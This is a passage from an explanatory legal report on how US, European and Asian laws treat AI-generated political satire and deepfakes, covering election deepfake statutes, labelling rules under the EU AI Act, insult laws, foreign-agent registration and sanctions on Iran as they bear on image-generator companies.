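| Montana | Unlabelled AI adverts that attack a candidate or party or deceive voters | Blocked for one former legislator and his committee |
| New Mexico | Unlabelled AI adverts, including some satire | In force, with a challenge filed in August 2026 |

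Hawaii's Act 191 had a narrower definition than California's law. It applied only to adverts for or against a candidate or ballot measure, and only if a reasonable viewer would believe that the person shown had really said or done what was depicted. In the decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's blog post *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, Judge Shanlyn Park found that Act 191 punished a mere "risk" of harm, that this standard was too vague, and that Hawaii had not ruled out less restrictive methods.

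The state had conceded that much of what Act 191 covered was already unprotected defamation, which made it harder to explain why Hawaii needed a new law. The label was again onerous, since it had to stay on screen for the whole video in letters at least as large as any other text, and anyone who altered existing footage had to cite the original. Hawaii's law applied only to fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe, so California's "authentic record" argument probably wouldn't have satisfied Park.

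Minnesota's law has survived so far because courts haven't decided whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person knows it is fake and intends to harm a candidate or influence the vote, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Kohls challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video.

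In *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026), the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota refused Kohls and Franson a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the state's ban on political deepfakes during their lawsuit. The court held that Kohls had no standing, meaning no legal injury that would let him sue, because the law didn't cover a video labelled as parody. Franson had waited 16 months to ask for the injunction, too long for a request that was supposed to be urgent (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

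This resembles California's argument about satire, but here it helped the state. It also makes the law's reach depend on context that people can easily remove. In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not in the video itself. When someone reposts the video without its title, as Musk did, viewers lose the label that put it outside the law. The court denied the petition, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a challenge by X's owner, X Corp., according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

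X Corp. has also had trouble with standing. In December 2025, a judge denied its request for an early ruling (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*). X Corp. amended its complaint, and the state asked for a dismissal, arguing that the company still hadn't shown a credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). The same judge had already rejected X's claim that Section 230 overrides the law. That ruling doesn't necessarily conflict with the California ruling on AB 2655, because Minnesota punishes people who knowingly share a fake with a particular intent, while California would have ordered platforms to take posts down.

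Montana's election deepfake law can affect ordinary political cartoons. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, coordinates adverts for a political committee that sent AI-made mailers about legislators' votes. One showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump to criticise support for a higher fuel tax, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Candidates and their allies complained to the state's election regulator.

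The regulator concluded in August 2026 that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, but Bartel and the committee feared prosecution over their next adverts. The following month Judge Susan Watters found their fear reasonable and barred the state from enforcing the law against them, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. She found only that the law "likely" violates the First Amendment, and her order doesn't protect anyone else in Montana.

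New Mexico exempts satire from its ban on knowingly misleading fakes close to an election, but some satirical adverts still need an AI disclaimer, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026) asks a federal court to block the disclaimer requirement, calling the notice "government-scripted". The Bee's lawyers, Alliance Defending Freedom, say on their page *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo* that the requirement applies all year and that fines can reach $20,000.

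### A company's right to refuse

All these decisions limit governments. A private company can refuse to make a cartoon of the president as a toddler even though no state could ban it, and the user has no First Amendment claim against the company. OpenAI could refuse to generate any picture of a living politician.

The Constitution may also protect the company's choice to refuse a request. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms make editorial judgements when they select and arrange posts in a feed, and that a state can't override those judgements just to get a better balance of views. The case was about social media, so it doesn't settle whether the same protection covers an image generator's refusals. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court confirmed that officials can't get round the First Amendment by threatening a company into suppressing speech for them.

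Mendez's ruling is therefore a poor argument that a generator should make unlabelled realistic fakes. He decided what California could punish, and a company can reasonably set a stricter rule for its own product.

The same distinction applies to watermarks. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* that laws forcing developers to add metadata to AI images are unconstitutional compelled speech, even if the metadata is purely factual. That objection doesn't apply to marks a company adds by choice. European law treats compulsory labels differently.

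### Who is liable for what a generator makes?

The law is much less clear about when a developer is liable for a picture that a user requested. Section 230 protects websites from liability for information provided by someone else. The user provides the idea, but the model produces the image, and the statute doesn't protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated material might fall outside Section 230, but his remark was not a ruling. A developer could argue that a generator is a tool, like a word processor, but a generator adds details the user didn't specify, such as the expression on the president's face.

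Even without Section 230, a politician who sued an AI developer for defamation would have to prove actual malice, which is difficult when no employee saw the picture before the user did. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host faced embezzlement claims. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT warned about errors, and that OpenAI had shown neither negligence nor actual malice. The case is an imperfect guide to images because the journalist had reason to doubt the answer, while a user who requests a fake confession usually wants to show it to other people, who will never see the warnings. A developer that kept hosting a defamatory video after a complaint might find it harder to deny knowing that the video was false.

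Some states have rules for the tools themselves. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 lets people sue over software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. A general image generator probably isn't covered, but a service built to imitate one politician might be. Shapanka, a lawyer at Covington, warns in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that, without federal rules or a consensus among the states, AI developers, campaigns and their suppliers face risks from outdated rules written for other problems.

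The most direct test so far involves sexual images. In May 2026, Minnesota banned AI "nudification", the creation of realistic nude images of real people, by a vote of 197 to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The state can fine companies that enable such images $500,000 per violation, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI, Musk's AI company and maker of the Grok chatbot, sued on First Amendment grounds five days before the law took effect.

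In September 2026 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In his decision, Frank said little about whether a state may hold a developer responsible for the pictures its users make.

In July 2025 the television comedy *South Park* showed a realistic deepfake of a naked Trump wandering through a desert. Under *Hustler*, Trump would have little chance of winning damages from the show's creators, but Minnesota might fine a company whose tool turned a photograph of him into a nude image for the same joke.

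## What do other countries allow, and when must a joke be labelled?

European law protects most political satire, but judges weigh it against the rights of the person mocked. Since 2 August 2026, professionals who publish realistic AI fakes in the European Union have had to label them, including satirical ones. China requires visible labels on most AI images, and Turkey and Thailand can imprison people for insulting a head of state. A single rule for a worldwide generator would have to be as strict as the harshest of these laws to satisfy them all.

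### How Strasbourg protects satire

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, but lets a state restrict it when that is "necessary in a democratic society", for example to protect someone's reputation. The judges therefore weigh free expression against the competing interest in each case, whereas *Hustler* gave American courts a fairly firm rule.

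The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), about a painting by Otto Mühl that a Vienna gallery showed in 1998. It depicted more than 30 people in sexual positions, including Mother Teresa and politicians from Austria's Freedom Party. Mühl painted exaggerated bodies and used newspaper photographs for the heads. Meischberger, a member of parliament and one of the politicians depicted, won a court order that barred the gallery from showing the painting again.

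Four of the seven Strasbourg judges found that the order violated Article 10. They called the painting a caricature because it plainly didn't depict reality, and wrote that satire "naturally aims to provoke and agitate". They also expected a politician to tolerate more criticism than a private person. But they relied partly on two facts that would seldom help a cartoonist. Meischberger was among the less famous people in the picture, and a visitor had already covered his painted body with red paint.

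The dissenting judges disagreed about why the gallery should lose. Judge Loucaides saw no satire in the painting because he could find no criticism in it, an objection close to Declercq's definition of satire. Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that it might be satire but thought it violated Meischberger's dignity. They cited a 1987 German decision that denied protection to a cartoon of a well-known politician as a pig copulating with another pig in judge's robes. The US Supreme Court unanimously protected a similarly crude joke about Jerry Falwell, so a European cartoonist who draws a leader in a sexual scene can be less sure of winning than an American one.

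The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Eon v. France* (2013) concerned a suspended fine of only €30. In 2008 Hervé Eon, a left-wing activist, held up a small placard as President Nicolas Sarkozy was about to pass. It read "Casse toi pov'con" ("Get lost, you sad prick"), which Sarkozy had said to a farmer who refused to shake his hand. French courts convicted Eon of insulting the president and imposed the fine.

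The Strasbourg judges found a violation by six votes to one. Eon had turned the president's own words into political criticism, and the judges thought criminal penalties for such satire would discourage others. They declined to decide whether a special offence of insulting the president was itself compatible with the Convention. France repealed the offence later in 2013, and the Council of Europe's *Eon v. France* presents the case as one that led to reform.

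The European Court of Human Rights asks how an "average reader" would understand a joke, and gives little weight to how the target understood it, according to *Article 10 Artistic expression*, a summary by the court's registry. The court doesn't protect satire that glorifies terrorism or shows blatant hatred. It ruled against a French cartoonist over a drawing about the attacks of 11 September 2001, and against a comedian over an anti-Semitic sketch. Explosive Media's picture of Netanyahu drinking blood might therefore get less protection in Europe than in the United States.

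### Borrowing someone else's work

European copyright law is more permissive than American law toward people who use a familiar work to mock something else. *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began with a calendar that a politician from the Flemish party Vlaams Belang handed out in Ghent. Its cover imitated that of an old comic book, on which a character throws coins to a crowd. On the calendar, the mayor of Ghent throws the coins, and the people picking them up wear veils or are people of colour.

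The EU's top court ruled that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. It doesn't have to mock the original, a requirement that *The Cat NOT in the Hat!* failed to meet in the United States. Snicklink's "Blockade" song, which borrows a French pop hit to make fun of Trump, would therefore have a better defence in Europe.

Even if a parody meets both conditions, a national court must still balance the parodist's free expression against the copyright owner's interests. The heirs of the comic's author said the calendar had a racist message. The EU judges left the Belgian court to decide whether it did, but held that owners have a legitimate interest in keeping their work from being associated with discrimination.

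The exception also varies between countries. Veliscu and Tihon explain in an account of the German rules that a 2001 directive let each member state choose whether to adopt it, and a later directive made it compulsory only for certain online uses. A related exception for pastiche may help people who copy a style. In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pastiche includes open stylistic imitation if the new work engages in a recognisable artistic "dialogue" with the old one. The court's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026) adds that the exception doesn't cover every creative use. The makers of a Lego-style Trump video could try to rely on this exception, but they would have to show that the video engages with Lego and doesn't just use its look.

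### The European Union's labelling rule

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has three rules for deepfakes:

- Anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake, other than for personal purposes, must disclose that the content is "artificially generated or manipulated".
- If the deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work, the maker must still disclose it, but in an appropriate way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".
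- The duty doesn't apply to uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), postponed other parts of the AI Act but not these rules. Article 50(2) also requires developers to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

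The European Commission's publications are not fully consistent about what that extension covers. Its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a web page about the voluntary code, describes the extension loosely enough to suggest that it also covers labels on deepfakes. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the extension to the developers' marks. The guidelines are the better authority because they are later and more precise, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

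#### Who has to label

A student who makes a deepfake of a politician for fun and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, because this counts as personal use under the guidelines. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* describes an earlier draft that interpreted the exemption more narrowly, using the example of a deepfake that criticises a local politician. In the final version, the exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity or acts in a professional role, so a comedian with a paying audience would have to label the same video.

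The duty also applies to professionals outside the EU if they expect people in the EU to see the deepfake, and posting it on the open internet is enough. But it applies only to those who used the AI system or had it used on their behalf. Someone who reposts another person's video has no duty under Article 50(4), so the rule wouldn't have applied to Elon Musk when he shared the fake Kamala Harris advert without its parody label. The Commission only encourages people who spread such content to keep the labels on it.

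#### What counts as a deepfake, and as a joke

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is AI content that looks like existing people, objects, places or events and that someone could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The toddler cartoon doesn't meet this definition. The guidelines give an AI-made cartoon of a historical event as an example of content that isn't a deepfake. They also exclude impossible scenes that could not mislead anyone, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The company that runs the generator must still add a machine-readable mark to the cartoon, because Article 50(2) has no exception for satire.

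In the EU, content may count as a deepfake if it would fool children, elderly people or others who know little about AI and are likely to see it, even if it wouldn't fool the average viewer. The maker's intentions don't matter. American courts in libel cases consider a reasonable reader, and the European Court of Human Rights considers an average one, so a spoof could be safe from a lawsuit but still need a label in the EU.

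The European Commission defines satirical works as those meant to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour. Its example is a manipulated image that places a politician in a scene "clearly meant to criticise in a humorous manner" a policy he supports. The style, the setting and the audience's expectations must make the satire evident to the people who see it. If it is ambiguous, the ordinary labelling duty applies. A deepfake that both informs and entertains is treated as informative.

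The lighter duty therefore covers only content that is realistic enough to fool somebody but still obviously a joke. Judged only on content, the sombrero video might qualify, because it includes mariachi music and a drawn-on moustache alongside Chuck Schumer's fake speech. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears almost certainly would not, because nothing in the picture suggests a joke.

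#### What the label looks like

The code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, offers a ready-made way to comply. Signatories promise to put an icon or label where people will notice it at once, normally inside the image or video itself, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They can use an EU icon, which comes in three versions. For evident satire, they promise to disclose the deepfake without hampering the work, the same test as in the Act. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have since found the code adequate. Anyone who doesn't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

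This flexible standard avoids the size problem that helped to defeat California's label, but satirists have to guess what an "appropriate" label is. A small icon in the corner of a spoof speech probably wouldn't spoil the joke, but cropping the video might remove it. People who start watching late could miss a notice in the opening seconds, and the guidelines advise repeating it where possible if late viewing is likely.

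The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is whichever is lower. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so a comedian who forgot a labelling icon should expect a much smaller fine.

Labelling a realistic AI nude of a politician does not make it acceptable. The 2026 amendment bans people from using AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It also bans companies from offering tools that foreseeably produce such images without adequate safeguards. The recital explaining the ban excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body" but gives satire no separate exemption. A painting like Mühl's, with its exaggerated bodies, would probably be outside the ban. A similarly realistic AI version of *South Park*'s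 naked Trump could fall under it if it showed his genitals.

### Denmark, India, South Korea and China

Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give people control over realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice. Its bill would make it unlawful to publish such an imitation without consent until 50 years after the person's death. Caricature, satire, parody and pastiche would be exempt, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. The person depicted could demand removal and claim compensation. The law was planned to start on 31 March 2026, and its final terms could differ from the bill.

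India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require companies that offer AI tools to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video and to embed lasting metadata. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. The rules have no specific exception for satire, but they cover only content that looks real, so they don't apply to an obvious cartoon. A company that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post. Companies also have only three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, which leaves little time to work out whether something is a joke.

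South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must label what their generative AI produces and make it clear when realistic content is artificial. For artistic and creative works, they can do this in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment. Fines can reach 30 million won, about $20,000, though the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. The election law, which is much harsher, bans using realistic AI fakes to campaign in the 90 days before a vote. It has no exception for satire, and the maximum penalty is seven years in prison.

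China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI content since 1 September 2025. Most generated images, including cartoons, need the visible label, and there is no exception for satire. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must then keep a record for at least six months. Penalties come from other laws, including those on cybersecurity. China also bans AI content that damages the country's image or undermines state power, so a label wouldn't make a cartoon mocking Xi Jinping acceptable.

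### Where insulting a leader is a crime

Article 299 of Turkey's penal code punishes insulting the president with one to four years in prison, and more if the insult is public. Vedat Şorli spent about two months in detention over Facebook posts, one of them a caricature of Barack Obama kissing President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who is wearing a dress. A Turkish court then gave him a suspended sentence of more than 11 months. In 2021 the Strasbourg court ruled for Şorli and went further than it had in *Eon*, telling Turkey to bring Article 299 into line with the Convention. Turkish prosecutors have continued to use the article.

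In Thailand, defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent carries three to 15 years in prison for each offence. The law also covers cartoons. In 2023 a Bangkok court sentenced a man to two years for selling calendars with pictures of yellow ducks, which it found mocked the king. Pro-democracy protesters had used inflatable ducks as a symbol. A generator that checked only for the king's face would not have flagged these pictures.

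Germany's parliament abolished a similar law against insulting foreign heads of state after a case against a comedian made it embarrassing. In March 2016 Jan Böhmermann read an obscene poem about Erdoğan on public television, introducing it as an example of what German law did not allow. Turkey asked for a prosecution under the law, which was rarely used, and Angela Merkel's government authorised one. Prosecutors dropped the case that October, and the abolition took effect at the start of 2018.

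Some insults remained illegal after the repeal. In a separate civil case, a Hamburg court barred Böhmermann from repeating most of the poem. Germany also still punishes people who disparage its own president, and since 2021 it has punished some insults to politicians more severely.

### The same cartoon in six places

Suppose someone asks a generator for a cartoon of Turkey's president as a crying toddler, and a professional comedian asks it for a realistic clip of him sobbing at a summit. The table shows how the main rules would apply if the cartoon and the clip were both meant and presented as jokes.

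| Place | Toddler cartoon | Realistic clip |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Protected | Usually protected if viewers wouldn't take it for fact |
| European Union | No visible label required | Label required, but a lighter one if the satire is evident |
| India | Outside the labelling rules | Label required |
| South Korea | The AI company must mark it as AI-made | The AI company must make its origin clear |
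| China | Visible label required | Visible label required |
| Turkey | Possible prison sentence | Possible prison sentence |

The cartoon is protected in the United States and needs a label in China, and its maker could go to prison for it in Turkey. A label would satisfy several of these laws, but it wouldn't help in Turkey, because the offence there is the insult, whether or not anyone is deceived.

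### What a global company can do

A company could apply one rule everywhere. This is easy for hidden marks, which OpenAI already adds to ChatGPT images. Visible labels on everything would be more of a nuisance, and experiments give little reason to think that telling viewers a cartoon is AI-made changes its effect. A single worldwide rule on insults would cause bigger problems. If the company followed the strictest law, a user in Ohio couldn't mock the king of Thailand, and any government could restrict satire everywhere by passing an insult law. If it followed American law everywhere, it would break the law in other countries and put its staff there at legal risk.

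Rules based on the user's location would let the company obey each country's law without imposing it on the rest of the world. But Turkish users would lose a way to mock the leader with the most power over them, while Germans could still do so. Users could get around the check with a VPN, and travellers' access would change when they crossed a border. The user's location also doesn't settle which law applies, since a picture made in Berlin can spread in Istanbul, and the EU's labelling duty can apply to professionals who have never been to the EU. The company would need lawyers to keep track of dozens of changing laws, and examples such as the duck calendar to know what counts as an insult in each country.

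The company could instead follow local labelling rules but refuse to enforce insult laws. It would risk fines and losing the whole market. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some posts by Grok, xAI's chatbot, after prosecutors began investigating answers that allegedly insulted Erdoğan. Users would face a greater risk than the company, because a person in Turkey could go to prison for a picture the generator made, and the account records could become evidence. A warning before the picture appears would let users decide whether to take that risk, though it could also scare them off.

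A company that refuses to enforce insult laws would also have to decide which laws count as insult laws. The 2021 Strasbourg ruling gives it a principled reason to reject Turkey's Article 299, since Turkey has accepted that court's authority. Thailand has not, so the company would have to rely on broader human rights standards or its own judgement there. Germany's tougher penalty for insulting politicians is a harder case, because Germany is a democracy with independent courts, but the law can still punish someone for a crude joke about a minister.

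## Does the law change when the speaker is a government?

The law does change, but the differences rarely concern the content of the joke. A foreign government posting from abroad has no free-speech rights under the US Constitution, but Americans have a right to see what it posts. People who spread its material inside the United States on its behalf usually have to register as foreign agents and label the material. Sanctions also stop American companies from providing most services to Iran's government. The US government can ridicule its own citizens fairly freely, and they have few ways to sue.

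### Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back unsealed foreign mail that the Treasury classed as "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item unless the card came back within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law without dissent. The justices thought having to request such mail in writing would deter people from receiving it, especially teachers and others who might fear for their jobs.

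*Lamont v. Postmaster General* was the first ruling to recognise a reader's First Amendment "right to receive", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. Justice William Brennan wrote separately that the cases "might be troublesome" if they had depended on the foreign sender's rights.

The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the sender's position in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020), although the case concerned funding rather than propaganda. Congress had required groups that took American AIDS funding to oppose prostitution. American groups won an exemption in 2013 and later wanted one for their foreign affiliates. The court refused, five to three, holding that "foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights".

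Iran's embassy in South Africa couldn't use the First Amendment to fight a U.S. order blocking the "Blockade" song. An American who wanted to watch the song could challenge the order on those grounds, and X probably could too, on its own behalf. A foreign student in Ohio would have a stronger claim than the embassy, because foreigners inside the United States can have constitutional rights.

It is less clear how *Lamont* applies to propaganda that hides its source. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The government had argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw, but the justices relied on the risk to users' data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* interprets *Lamont* broadly, as protecting a right to choose one's media even when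 the government calls them dangerous.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Meese v. Keene* (1987) was narrower than lawyers sometimes suggest when they cite it as proof that a government can require labels on foreign propaganda. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The Justice Department had classified them as "political propaganda", a term that the law on foreign agents then used for any material meant to influence Americans on behalf of a foreign client. Keene submitted a poll in which 49.1% of people said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who showed such films.

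The court allowed the term by five votes to three, because the law defined it neutrally and nobody needed permission to see the films. The duty to label them was not at issue, but the majority favored disclosure, which gives viewers more information and lets the exhibitor respond. A plain label naming a foreign sponsor would therefore probably survive a challenge. Keene's poll also suggests that people care about a state sponsor, though it measured their view of the candidate, not the films.

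### Working for a foreign government in the United States

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government or another foreign client. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Agents and Propaganda*, someone can become an agent by acting at a foreign client's "order" or "request", even without a contract or pay. A federal appeals court held in 1982 that a request falls between a command and a plea, so a casual suggestion isn't enough.

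Agents must register within ten days of agreeing to the work, and before they start it, according to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They must also report every six months. A wilful violation can bring five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The U.S. Code's *Filing and labeling of political propaganda* (2023) requires agents to put a "conspicuous statement" on their material that they are distributing it for the foreign client, and to send copies to the Justice Department within 48 hours. Its title keeps the term "political propaganda", which Congress replaced in most of the text in 1995.

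The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has no exception for satire, and its exemption for the fine arts doesn't cover political work for a foreign client. Suppose a foreign ministry asks an American cartoonist to draw Trump as a crying toddler, to turn Americans against tariffs. The First Amendment would protect the drawing under *Hustler v. Falwell*, but the cartoonist would still have to register as a foreign agent and label the drawing when distributing it for the ministry.

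The labelling duty applies only to agents "within the United States", so it doesn't cover Explosive Media in Tehran, Iran's embassy in Tajikistan or a hidden network run from China. Diplomats accredited to Washington are exempt for official work, which would probably include the Chinese embassy's tariff cartoons. The nurse in Milwaukee who makes pro-Iranian Lego clips is in the country but has no known government client. If an Iranian official asked him for the next clip and he agreed, he would probably have to register.

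FARA is most useful when a foreign state secretly pays people inside the United States. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with funnelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. Several of the commentators said they hadn't known where the money came from.

Such prosecutions may become rarer. A February 2025 memorandum from the attorney general limited criminal FARA charges to cases resembling traditional espionage, as Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* explains. The government can still sue to make an agent register. It also plans rules to clarify how to label digital media, but Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reported in August that they had no publication date. For now, it is unclear what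 a conspicuous statement should look like on a 15-second clip.

The company behind a generator probably doesn't become a foreign agent just by making a picture at a client's request. FARA defines political activity by what the person doing it believes or intends, and a company that doesn't know its user works for a ministry doesn't intend to influence anyone about tariffs. The risk would be greater if the company signed a contract with the ministry to design the campaign.

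### Sanctions and the unfinished cartoon

Sanctions on Iran are a more immediate problem for an American generator company. The eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*, a government copy of the rules as of 7 August 2026, bans Americans and American companies from supplying services to Iran or its government without permission. The ban also applies to the Iranian government's offices abroad, including its embassy in South Africa. It covers anyone else "to the extent" that they act for that government, even if they are not on a sanctions list. Explosive Media probably meets this definition when it makes a video that officials have commissioned.

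Congress exempted information from these bans. *OFAC Notable Applications of Definition of Information or Informational Materials* quotes the statute, which protects trade in publications, films, photographs and similar material "regardless of format or medium of transmission". An American can therefore download a finished Lego-style video from Tehran or send back a finished cartoon. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok.

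The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs the sanctions, doesn't apply the exemption to work that is "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal, or to services that help create a work or alter it artistically. An American artist could sell the embassy an old cartoon of Trump but couldn't draw a new one to order or add a crown to the old one.

A generator is much more like the artist drawing to order, because the picture doesn't exist until the user asks for it. So the exemption is a weak defence for a company that knowingly makes pictures for an Iranian embassy. A separate licence for publishers allows some commissioned work, but it covers only books, journals and other written publications, and it doesn't apply when the Iranian government is a party.

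The law is less certain for ordinary Iranians. A standing licence permits services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", and the part quoted in *OFAC IRAN ITSR 31 CFR 560.540* lists social networking, photo and film sharing, automated translation and supporting cloud services, but not AI generators. OFAC (2024) describes the purpose as helping "ordinary Iranians" to resist their government's censorship and surveillance. A student in Tehran who makes a meme inside a chat app and sends it to friends might fit that purpose. An embassy posting propaganda plainly doesn't, though a 2014 version of the licence did allow free, publicly available communication services even for Iran's government. That version would not have covered a paid image generator, and would have covered a free one only if it counted as a communication service.

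OFAC's "fully created" rule is also open to challenge, since the statute contains no such limit. An appeals court accepted OFAC's interpretation in 2011 in *United States v. Amirnazmi*, the case of a chemical engineer convicted of illegal dealings with Iran, including supplying software. But in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so another court might decide differently. A company that relied on that possibility would be taking a large risk.

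The more practical difficulty is identifying sanctioned users. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, can impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know it was dealing with one. Blocking Iranian IP addresses would miss embassies abroad and VPN users, and shut out many students. Checking names against the sanctions list would miss contractors who aren't on it.

A model that anyone can download is closer to exempt material, because the developer has already finished it and provides no further service. But OFAC's rules treat some software separately, and a court might not regard a model as information.

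Companies can apply to the Treasury for individual permission, but the terms are changing. In August 2026 the Treasury began a broader campaign against Iran, which International Trade Insights' *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) describes. The next month it revised how it considers applications, according to OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

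Sanctions are a poor substitute for a rule about propaganda. They would bar a company from making a birthday card for the Iranian embassy as well as a cartoon of Trump. The United States has no comparable general ban on services to China's government, so sanctions alone wouldn't have stopped the "Tech and Tariffs" users.

### The European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik

The European Union has gone further than the United States by blocking foreign state media from reaching willing viewers. In March 2022, within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it banned the distribution of content from Sputnik and several RT channels on television, websites and apps. RT's French company sued, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban in July 2022.

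The judges accepted that the ban interfered with RT France's freedom of expression, then asked whether the interference was justified. They found that the Russian state controlled the channel and that the channel's coverage had supported the invasion. They also gave weight to the war on the EU's border and to the ban's limits, since it was temporary and still let the company do research and interviews. On this reasoning, neither state ownership alone nor a few false reports would have been enough to justify the ban.

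The EU ban applies to whatever the listed outlets distribute, so it covers an RT comedy sketch as well as a news bulletin. It doesn't cover Explosive Media or Iran's embassies. The EU could try to add them, but it would need evidence of similar control and conduct. Explosive Media's admission that the government is a "customer" is much weaker evidence than the judges had about RT. A German comedian's song that an embassy only reposted would be an even weaker case.

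An American version of this ban would probably not survive *Lamont*, since European viewers can't get the channels even if they ask. The United States sanctioned Sputnik's parent company in September 2024, but the sanctions restrict its money and business dealings, and Americans can still read what it publishes.

### When a government mocks its own citizens

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to silence others, but it doesn't require the government to be neutral in its own messages. Lawyers call this the government speech doctrine. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court let a city display a Ten Commandments monument in its park while rejecting a different monument from a small religious group. Justice Clarence Thomas quoted an earlier dissent in his separate opinion in the Court's 2020 case on AIDS funding: "The First Amendment does not mandate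 a viewpoint-neutral government." The White House can therefore post a cartoon of protesters covered in sludge without also posting one that flatters them.

The government's freedom to speak is weaker than a citizen's right to speak. Congress could stop funding White House memes, but it couldn't forbid a comedian to make the same ones. The Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials also can't use threats to silence people. For example, a spokesman can call a protester a loser but can't threaten to prosecute her for protesting.

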